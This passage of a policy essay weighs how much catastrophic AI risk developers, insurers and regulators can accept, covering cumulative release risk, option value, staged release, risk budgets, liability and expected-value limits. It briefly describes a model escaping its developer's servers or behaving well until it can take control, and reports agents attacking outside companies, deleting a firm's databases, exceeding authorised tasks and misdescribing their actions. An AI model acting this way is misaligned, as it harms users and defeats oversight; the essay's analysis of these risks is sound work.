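The formula overstates the danger when the risks from different releases share one cause. Suppose the only danger is a 2% chance that current training methods make every sufficiently capable model try to take control. If the methods have this flaw, the first such model causes the disaster, and if they don't, none of the models will. The total risk from 35 releases is therefore 2%, while the formula gives 51%. If nobody knows how the risks are connected, the total for 35 releases at 2% each could be anywhere from 2% to 70%.

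A company can use this argument only if it lowers its risk estimate as safe releases accumulate. If its assessors take the clean record into account and still put the thirty-sixth model's risk at 2%, that 2% adds to the total, regardless of what caused the earlier risks. The clean record may also provide little evidence of safety if the earlier models were too weak to cause the disaster. If the risk rises with each generation, as Christiano's estimates imply, applying the first model's risk to every model will understate the total.

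### The value of waiting

A decision-maker who can't reverse a choice may gain by postponing it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) developed this idea for environmental decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Clearing the forest now would rule out preserving it later, while waiting keeps both options open. In the meantime, the government might discover that the forest's plants contain valuable genetic information. The option value of waiting is the expected gain from being able to act on what people learn.

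The same reasoning applies to an AI release. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being safe and a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it now gains 100 units of value if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous. If the developer waits instead, the gain from a safe model falls to 90.

| Choice | If the model is safe (95%) | If it is dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
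| Wait, learn which case holds, release only if safe | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 90 | −1,000 | 35.5 |

Releasing now has a positive expected value, so a developer that considered only whether to release would go ahead. Waiting is worth 40.5 units more than releasing now if the developer learns whether the model is safe, but 9.5 units less if the developer learns nothing.

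Waiting can be the right choice even if extra tests would miss most dangerous models. If the tests would catch a dangerous model 19% of the time and never flag a safe one, waiting would be worth exactly as much as releasing now. With any better test, waiting would be better. This is a low bar, but a developer would still need some reason to think its tests could meet it.

The argument also depends on irreversibility. Suppose the developer could recall a dangerous model quickly, so that releasing it lost 50 units instead of 1,000. Releasing now would then be worth 92.5 units, more than waiting for perfect information. When a company can undo its mistakes, releasing the product is often the fastest way to learn.

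Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where a government that delays to avoid unrecoverable spending may allow irreversible warming. If an AI model would speed up the discovery of medicines, delaying its release would lead to the deaths of some patients who might have lived. A calculation that includes the permanent harms of release should include these deaths too.

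Gan shows how much depends on what people do with the extra time. He models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outdoes top experts at nearly all intellectual work. He adopts the AI Futures Project's judgement that, at full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of an irreversible loss of control. He then caps the combined hazard from all companies at about 5% a month and allows a year's delay, which extends the period to 30 months.

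To stay under this ceiling, safety research would have to make the last model about 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be. In Gan's scenario, researchers using all of a company's computing power could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17.2 months, which is within the 30-month deadline. But if safety research were 43% less productive than Gan assumes, no schedule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

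Delay can also increase the risk from operating a model, which Gan separates from the risk of moving to a more capable one. The operating risk accumulates every month, so slower development adds to it, and the risk of moving falls only if people use the extra time to make later models safer. Gan's calculations are based on the AI Futures Project's guesses, not on data, and he points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The case for delay is therefore strongest when a developer can name the tests or research it would complete before releasing the model.

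### Some failures are harder to undo than others

Reversibility is a matter of degree, although the examples so far treat a decision as either reversible or irreversible. The OECD makes this point about forests. After people clear an ancient forest, a new one may grow that looks similar but has a different ecology.

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can restrict it, change its safeguards or switch it off. Switching it off prevents further harm through the developer's service, so a hosted release is at least partly reversible. But none of these steps can recall a virus design that the model has already given to a terrorist, or retrieve a stolen copy of the model. Rivals may also have trained their own models on its answers.

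Publishing a model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run it, is much harder to reverse. People can download the weights, copy them and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Neither the developer nor a regulator with recall powers can retrieve those copies. Publication isn't itself a catastrophe, and it lets outside researchers study the model closely. But a company that hosts a model can still publish it later, and once it has published the weights it can't go back to only hosting the model. The reasoning about option value therefore implies that a company should require stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model than before hosting it.

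Some catastrophes might not follow from any single irreversible decision. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

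She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices have given attackers access to critical systems, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

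Accumulative harm is difficult to govern through ordinary risk acceptance because each risk owner may be accepting only a risk of repairable harm. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a company that released a persuasive chatbot and another that automated a call centre might each have judged its own risk correctly. The cumulative risk formula doesn't help much because it adds up separate chances of disaster. In the scenario, each harm makes the next one worse, and the catastrophe can happen even if no single release could have caused it alone.

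One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread, but most economies recovered from it, so it gives little support to the claim that a collapse would be permanent. Critics might also say that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the monitoring systems would need a lot of development, but argues that the complexity is a reason to build them.

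The two kinds of catastrophe need different oversight. For the decisive kind, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced systems, much as treaties limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For the accumulative kind, she wants a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. The network would make somebody responsible for the combined effect of decisions that looked harmless to the people who made them.

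Even a takeover could happen so gradually that its point of no return is unclear. The AI Futures Project suggests several markers, ranging from a chief executive no longer being able to turn off their own data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. The later markers are clearer, but governments may have lost the power to intervene long before then. A risk owner who waited for unmistakable evidence that a failure was irreversible would therefore act too late.

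### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group, watches what happens and widens access if nothing seems seriously wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. This is a practical way to learn without committing fully, and several economists support something like it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) found that society does best to adopt a risky new technology gradually when people can learn about its dangers over time. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators choose between releasing a model immediately and first testing it in a sandbox, a restricted setting, after which they would decide whether to release it publicly or withdraw it.

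In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans prefers small experiments to a pause in development, because experiments can expose harms while people can still limit the damage. Gans (2024) also calls for changes to institutions and infrastructure that would make AI adoption easier to reverse. A hospital, for example, might keep enough trained staff to work without its diagnostic model if something went wrong.

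*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes the most general argument for expanding a technology in stages. It distinguishes learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by expanding its use, from learning by waiting, in which the effects become clearer with time. In the paper's model, a company can't scale its technology back after expanding, and it may care too little about harm to others. The paper proves that a regulator can get the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may expand in each period and is adjusted as evidence arrives. The worst case covers both what the company might privately know and how far its interests might differ from society's.

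The result depends on the model's assumption that a dangerous technology does no harm at zero scale and steadily more as its use expands, so a small enough trial does only a little damage. This describes many kinds of misuse well. If one in a million users would try to build a weapon, a trial with 1,000 users probably includes none of them, and the developer can vet those it admits.

Even a small trial could cause the whole disaster if the failure is loss of control, because a model able to escape from its developer's servers might do so while a dozen researchers were testing it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cautions that a staged decision counts as an option only if the possible loss is bounded, the company has a credible right to continue or stop, and there is a meaningful decision left to make later. A pilot in which the model took permanent control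 would meet none of these conditions.

A developer could respond by staging capability as well as access, pausing a training run at intervals to test the model in a tightly isolated system and continuing only if the results were good. Each advance should then be smaller, and researchers should have more chances to notice a problem. But they would still have to detect the danger before the model became able to evade them. A model that detected it was at an early stage, and had the goal of reaching a later one, would have a reason to behave well until then.

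### A shared risk budget

A risk budget limits the total risk of all decisions rather than the risk of each one. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk, defines a budget for a single system. The budget B is the sum of the maximum risks allowed for the system's datasets, hardware and models, and the system's overall risk R must not exceed B. A shared budget would limit the total risk across all frontier developers and releases. If that limit were 1%, a release with a 0.2% risk would use up about a fifth of it, and releases would have to stop once the budget was gone.

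A shared limit on total risk would correct the main error in accepting a 2% risk at each release. Developers would have to consider how much of the limit other companies had already used, and they would have a reason to make each model safer so that they could release more of them. Regulators would have to count the risk from internal use and training as well as public releases, and stop developers from avoiding the limit by combining several risky changes into one release.

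The AI Futures Project has proposed that outside assessors with employee-level access estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and that the government cap it, for instance at less than 1% existential risk per company per month. If three companies each posed a 1% risk per month, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40% after 17 months. The group describes a 1% cap as enormously high in one sense, compared with the aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. It chose 1% as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

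A monthly cap does not limit total risk, so a real budget would also have to count the risk that accumulates across months. If the industry stayed at Gan's ceiling of about 5% a month for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77%, slightly higher than in his full-speed scenario. Under the policy he studies most closely, companies first spend a period only on safety research, then develop at the original pace, and don't approach the ceiling until near the end. The chance of catastrophe is then far lower, at 8% even when safety research is barely productive enough for the policy to work.

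A risk budget that resets every year has the same weakness over a longer period. A 1% risk every year for a century leaves a 37% chance of survival, as in the doubling bet. The total stays limited indefinitely only if the yearly risk keeps falling. If regulators allowed a 1% risk in the first decade and halved that limit every decade after, the total would never exceed 2%.

The greatest practical difficulty is again measurement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an industry brief, points out that aviation regulators can base their limits on empirical data. A developer that can't show that a release's risk is below 1% can't show that it is below the one in 5,000 that a shared budget might allow. The AI Futures Project expects that companies would also press assessors for lower risk estimates. But even rough estimates could be enough to refuse a release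 whose risk clearly exceeded the remaining allowance.

### Why "never risk ruin" can't be a literal rule

Refusing every action that might cause an irreversible catastrophe would be a simpler response, but taken literally, that rule would forbid almost everything. The writer Nassim Taleb has built a precautionary argument on the danger of ruin. Häggström observes, however, that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off events that end in global catastrophe. A wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. Häggström would not object to a new AI model that had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation.

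The same problem arises in formal risk assessments, which combine an event's probability with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of safety cases for frontier AI, notes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, its severity would appear infinite. An assessor who took this literally would give a spelling checker and a superintelligent agent the same infinite score, as long as neither risk was exactly zero, and so could not use the score to decide which one to stop.

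Refusing to act can also carry a risk of ruin. If an AI model might help prevent an engineered pandemic, withholding it leaves some chance that the pandemic destroys civilisation. A rule against any risk of ruin, taken literally, would then forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

A sensible rule can still distinguish AI releases from street crossings by whether they foreseeably raise the risk of catastrophe. Nobody can tell whether crossing a particular street is more likely to start a war or prevent one, so staying at home doesn't foreseeably make the world safer. For a frontier model, there may be a specific account of how the release would raise the risk, supported by tests of what the model can do. A workable rule would set a threshold below which such a risk is too small to matter, and apply it to the total risk from all releases. If the threshold applied to each release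 separately, developers could stay under it every time and still make a catastrophe likely.

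## Can insurance or liability stand behind the decision?

The retailer's head of customer operations accepted a risk that others would help to bear. An insurer would pay part of the cost of a leak, and customers could claim compensation from the firm. Both arrangements can also make the firm safer, because the insurer has a reason to check the firm's security, and the threat of lawsuits gives the firm a reason to buy better controls. If insurance and liability worked for frontier AI, a developer's decision to accept a catastrophic risk would have an outside check, and some money would be available to compensate for harm.

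### Why insurers can't cover a worldwide catastrophe

An insurer needs many independent risks. Suppose it covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never have more than 130, so $130 million is nearly always enough to cover them. Now suppose all the businesses use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% yearly chance that a fault in the model harms every one of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

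AI use is similarly concentrated, with three companies supplying the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurance specialists and AI researchers (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But they can't price a fault in a widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

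The insurer also has to estimate the probability of a loss. If it thinks the yearly chance of paying out a $20 billion policy is between one in 10,000 and one in 20, the fair yearly premium is between $2 million and $1 billion. The insurer may go bankrupt if its estimate is too low, and will have no customers if it is too high.

Finally, the loss needs an upper limit. A contract can cap what the insurer pays, but the victims then bear any loss above the cap. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply six criteria, which include these three and an affordable premium. They conclude that losses from the failure of a widely shared model would not be independent, would have no clear maximum and would require a premium nobody would pay. They mainly considered business losses. In a catastrophe that reached every country, the victims would include the insurer's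 investors and the reinsurers that insure it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, and that American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus, the capital they hold beyond their liabilities, of about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in 2026 that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of, so the statement isn't a forecast, but it is consistent with the figures above for insurers' capacity.

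### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies. Berkley's exclusion would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said generative AI was a wide-ranging technology likely to cause more claims over time, but that it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion.

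In January 2026 Verisk, a data company that writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from a general liability policy, according to Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, so this number doesn't show how many policies contain one.

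By contrast, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had attacked outside companies, cyber insurers tended to clarify that existing policies still applied, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). They had little claims data and found the risk hard to price. Some were discussing exclusions for events in which one model harms many organisations at once. Cyber policies also usually exclude injuries and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, so they would pay little after an engineered pandemic.

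Several insurers now sell cover specifically for AI, but the sums are small. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the paper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Some of the compensation Anthropic has promised to other parties also has no upper limit.

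Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, 52.7% of the pairings were covered, 27.5% were unclear and 19.7% were excluded. The 52.7% is an upper bound because the researchers relied on public descriptions rather than the contracts. None of the products covered the combined losses from the failure of a shared model. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers had therefore ruled out several of the worst AI scenarios before they wrote any AI exclusions.

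### A firm that can't pay for what it risks

Without insurance, a company pays for the harm it causes out of its own assets. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough to pay what a court might order. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion takes a one in 1,000 risk of a catastrophe that would cost the world $50 trillion. Society's expected loss is $50 billion. The firm can lose no more than its $500 billion, so its expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, or 1% of society's.

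This changes which safeguards the firm will buy. A control that cost $5 billion and halved the risk would save society $25 billion on average but the firm only $0.25 billion, so a firm that considered only its own money would turn it down. Such a firm would also be indifferent between a $50 trillion catastrophe and a $100 trillion one, since either would bankrupt it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this point about an AI system that kills a million people.

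| Who pays | Amount available | Share of a $50 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| An AI policy of the size Munich Re offers | $50 million | 0.0001% |
| The most commercial cover one company could buy | $20 billion | 0.04% |
| The firm itself | $500 billion | 1% |
| All American property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion | 2.2% |

Even the firm's 1% is generous, because a company's market value would probably collapse after it caused a catastrophe. After human extinction there would be no claimant and no court, so the firm's legal liability would be zero. Its executives would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason for caution, but they would have that reason without liability law.

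Trout doubts that an inability to pay is the industry's main problem. In 2025 he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all survive a $20 billion liability, while several AI start-ups might not. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks overconfidence and the race for market share distort their decisions more. He may well be right about accidents of that size. But no company could pay $50 trillion in damages, so a reckless company would be no worse off than a careful one after the same disaster.

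### What shareholders and directors stand to lose

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose the money they invested but don't normally have to pay the company's debts. An investor who owns 1% of the $500 billion firm can lose at most $5 billion, even if the firm does trillions of dollars of harm, and collects 1% of the profits if all goes well. The rule doesn't protect the company's own assets or excuse an executive who personally commits a crime or a civil wrong.

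Directors have separate duties. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the *Caremark* case established that a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring and reporting. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, directors can be liable if they utterly fail to create such a system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Liability is hard to establish because only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight shows the necessary lack of good faith.

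*Caremark* therefore requires boards to watch for risks but doesn't limit how much risk they may take. A board that appointed a safety committee, read its reports and knowingly accepted a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe would probably have met this duty. Directors also owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so the family of someone who died in an AI disaster couldn't sue under it. Any damages would usually go to the company.

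The duty is stricter about lawbreaking, which directors may not knowingly allow for profit. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks. A board that knew its company was ignoring its framework would therefore be in real legal danger, while one that had approved a weak framework would be much safer.

Directors also have their own insurance, which pays for their legal defence and many settlements. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that AI exclusions will spread to these policies. Directors would then risk more of their own money, which could make them more careful or deter careful people from joining the board.

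### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has the most developed plan for using liability against risks too large to compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters for which nobody could collect compensation. He proposes that courts charge for that harm earlier, through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. A company would owe them after a smaller accident that showed it had taken an uninsurable risk.

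Weil's aim is for a company to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm it expects to cause, as he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe, L its cost, and q the chance of a smaller accident that reveals the danger. In a simple version of the plan, the punitive damages D have to satisfy:

qD = pL, so D = pL/q

For the firm above, pL is $50 billion. If the chance of a revealing accident is 50%, the damages should be $100 billion, which the firm can pay. At 10%, they should be $500 billion, the firm's entire value. At 1%, they should be $5 trillion, and the firm is judgment-proof again. The plan can therefore charge this firm in full only if revealing accidents are at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. If they are, the plan raises the firm's expected cost from 1% of the expected harm to 100%.

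Weil recognises that some catastrophes may give no such warning. He writes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks of this kind, and that it can't hold a leading company responsible for making its rivals hurry. A model that behaved well until it could take control would be a clear example of a danger that gives no warning.

Companies might also prevent the accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. A developer could train its agents never to delete a customer's files, which would avoid many lawsuits but do little about a model that hides its aims. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes setting damages according to how closely the two risks are connected, so that a company pays most for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The principle is sensible,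 but a court would need to know how strong that connection is, as well as p and L, and experts disagree widely about all three.

American law is also an obstacle to Weil's plan. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. After a $100 million accident, a $500 billion award would be 5,000 times the compensation. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of event the plan depends on, but Claims Journal found no reported damage from it or the other rogue-agent incidents, so a court might have had little compensation on which to base a punitive award.

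### Making companies buy insurance

Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises the insurance rule, which would require more cover as a model's dangerous capabilities grew. No such policy could pay for a worldwide catastrophe, but the rule is meant to give an outside insurer a financial reason to inspect the developer.

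Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for part of its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by making customers pay part of each loss, charging risky customers more, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety rules. Compulsory insurance makes the world safer only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

Insurers have set encouraging precedents. According to Trout and colleagues, they helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which was causing fires, and later paid for crash tests that helped make cars safer. An AI insurer could similarly require narrow permissions for agents and separate backups for customers' data. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the databases and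 backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent's access token had too many permissions, a fault that an insurer could have found and reflected in the premium.

Some small failures have the same causes as large ones. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model exceeded its authorised tasks and described its actions inaccurately. An insurer would have reason to charge more for an agent that did either. If higher premiums led developers to correct these behaviours in weak models, the developers might learn methods that also worked on strong ones. Trout makes a similar argument about disasters short of extinction. Where the risk of such disasters is correlated with the risk of extinction, reducing the first should also reduce the second.

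But an insurer has its own version of the judgment-proof problem. A company that has sold a $50 million policy loses the same $50 million whether the accident costs $60 million or $50 trillion, so it has no financial reason to study the difference. Insurers also compete for customers, and Trout acknowledges that some have charged too little to win business or encouraged box-ticking. Leung and colleagues cite a follow-up study of 3,054 AI incidents that found little relation between how often a threat occurred and how widely insurers covered it. Insurers offered more cover for a model's gradual loss of accuracy, which had no recorded incidents, than for deepfake fraud, the most frequent type of recent incident.

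The insurance might not pay out after a loss of control, either. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Hugging Face attack, suggests that the victim's cyber policy might well pay out. The developer's policy is less certain to do so, because it generally requires a wrongful act by the developer, and an agent may do harm without any identifiable human error.

Trout wants to require developers to insure against catastrophic accidents only, since they already have commercial reasons to fix ordinary faults in their products. He would prefer them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and would forbid each company from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Members of a mutual pay for one another's disasters, so they have a reason to report careless rivals and share safety research. Trout works for an AI insurer that might profit from such a law, though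 he states that it didn't fund the research. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he was careful not to claim that insurance could fully replace regulation.

### The nuclear model and its liability cap

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for combining these ideas. It created layers of cover for American nuclear power when no insurer would bear the whole risk of a reactor accident. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country pays a share of the excess. Trout and colleagues put this second layer at about $13 billion, but the figure changes with inflation and the number of reactors. It was closer to $15 billion after an inflation adjustment in October 2023.

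The industry's liability ends there, at roughly $15–16 billion in total. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer. The Act commits Congress to consider how to compensate any remaining victims, but doesn't set aside a fund for them.

An AI version would have some advantages over leaving each company on its own. If five developers worth $500 billion each had to pay for any member's catastrophe, they could cover up to 5% of a $50 trillion loss instead of 1%. They would also have a strong reason to inspect one another. A government backstop could keep insurance available after a smaller disaster. Trout and colleagues note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover so quickly that aircraft were grounded and construction projects stopped until governments stepped in.

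One limit of the parallel is that it may be unclear what would trigger a payment. People can usually tell when a reactor has released radiation and whose reactor it was. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what would count as an AI incident. An attack might involve a developer's model, another company's software and a criminal's instructions. The slow accumulation of harms that Kasirzadeh describes might never produce an event that anyone could claim for.

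The liability cap is the most serious objection. If the $500 billion firm could never owe more than $15 billion, its expected loss from a one in 1,000 catastrophe would fall from $0.5 billion to $15 million. Society's expected loss would still be $50 billion, so the firm would bear 0.03% of the risk instead of 1%. The public would carry the rest without charging for it, which would subsidise the company and give it even less reason to reduce the danger.

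Supporters can answer that electric utilities refused to build nuclear plants until insurance limited their losses, and that the Act has held them to regular inspections and shared responsibility. Trout and colleagues add that the government has made a modest net profit from the arrangement. But the subsidy is the promise to deal with a very rare accident, so a profit during decades without one is weak evidence of the subsidy's size. The argument about investment is also weaker for AI, because developers are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars without a cap on their liability. Lawmakers could adopt the shared layers and leave the company that caused the disaster liable for everything above them.

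Trout suggests that the government could instead charge developers a premium for the risks no private insurer will take. For extinction, this would be a tax on danger, and the government could spend the money on safety. Its clear advantage over damages is that the company pays before a catastrophe. For a potential loss of $50 trillion, the fair charge would be $5 billion at a one in 10,000 risk, $50 billion at one in 1,000, and $500 billion, the firm's entire value, at one in 100. Officials can't yet tell these risk levels apart, so they couldn't set the charge accurately. But even the lowest of these charges is ten times the $0.5 billion that the firm would count as its own expected loss at a one in 1,000 risk.

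## Can expected value set an acceptable level of risk?

Weil's punitive damages and Trout's premium both depend on multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its cost. The same calculation could set the acceptable level of risk directly. A developer could go ahead if the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm, and would otherwise have to stop.

Häggström considers a new AI model with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. In a population of eight billion, that is 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

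The benefits could still be larger if, for example, the model also sped up medical research enough to save 20,000 people. A decision-maker who looked only at the 8,000 expected deaths would withhold the model, and on average 12,000 more people would die. The main argument for expected value is that it counts the harm from withholding a model as well as the harm from releasing it. It also makes people state their assumptions, so a critic can say which number is wrong.

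Häggström takes the 8,000 deaths seriously but does not declare the release wrong on that basis alone. The figure comes from multiplying a very small probability by a very large harm, and decision theorists still disagree about whether this method is valid.

Other people choose a number directly. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson describes his "Faust parameter" as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought it might be as high as 2%, or 160 million expected deaths. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development. The same person could give different numbers under the two definitions, because the risk worth taking depends on the benefit offered in return.

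Aaronson separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He therefore favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He has since become more worried, and wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments need to be more cautious about AI. His 2% was a personal judgement rather than a calculation. Economists have tried to derive a limit on acceptable risk from how much people value their lives and their standard of living.

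### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever.

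A planner chooses T to maximise expected utility, where utility measures how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption, and being dead counts as zero. The planner should run the AI for another year as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. Population size drops out because the loss and the gain are both proportional to it.

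Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States. Americans' willingness to pay for small reductions in their risk of death implies that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth around $10 million, or $250,000 per remaining year. That is about six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000.

If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk, the planner should run it until v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. At a value of 1, which is logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being has no upper limit. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

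| Relative risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice in all three cases is never to run the AI. A planner with logarithmic utility would therefore accept a one in three chance of ending humanity if the yearly risk were 1%, but none if it were 2%. Jones calls both estimates "completely made up". Current methods can't tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, so in the logarithmic case the model can't be used to decide whether to run the AI.

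### A simplified version

The following illustration is simpler than Jones's model but uses his value of life. Suppose AI would permanently multiply everyone's consumption by ten, at a single risk p of extinction. Set today's consumption at 1, the utility of a year of life today at 6 and the utility of death at 0. The gamble breaks even when:

(1 − p) × u(10) = u(1), so p = 1 − u(1)/u(10)

With logarithmic utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c. Multiplying consumption by ten adds ln 10 (about 2.3) to utility, so the break-even risk is ln 10/(6 + ln 10), or about 28%.

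With a relative risk aversion of 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Utility is again 6 today, but ten times the consumption raises it only to 6.9. The break-even risk is 0.9/6.9, or about 13%. Utility stays below 7 however rich people become, so no increase in consumption could justify a risk of more than one in seven, about 14%.

The answer also depends on how much a year of life is worth relative to consumption. The more it is worth, the less risk to life people should accept to become richer.

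| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility | Break-even risk, risk aversion of 2 | Highest possible, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 23% | 25% |
| 6 | 28% | 13% | 14% |
| 12 | 16% | 7% | 8% |

Changing only these assumptions moves the break-even risk for the same tenfold gain from 7% to 43%. Economists have some evidence about both, from what people pay for safety and how they treat financial risks. But it comes from small risks to one person at a time, such as those workers accept for extra wages in a dangerous job, and nobody has observed people trading money against human extinction.

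### Longer lives and later generations

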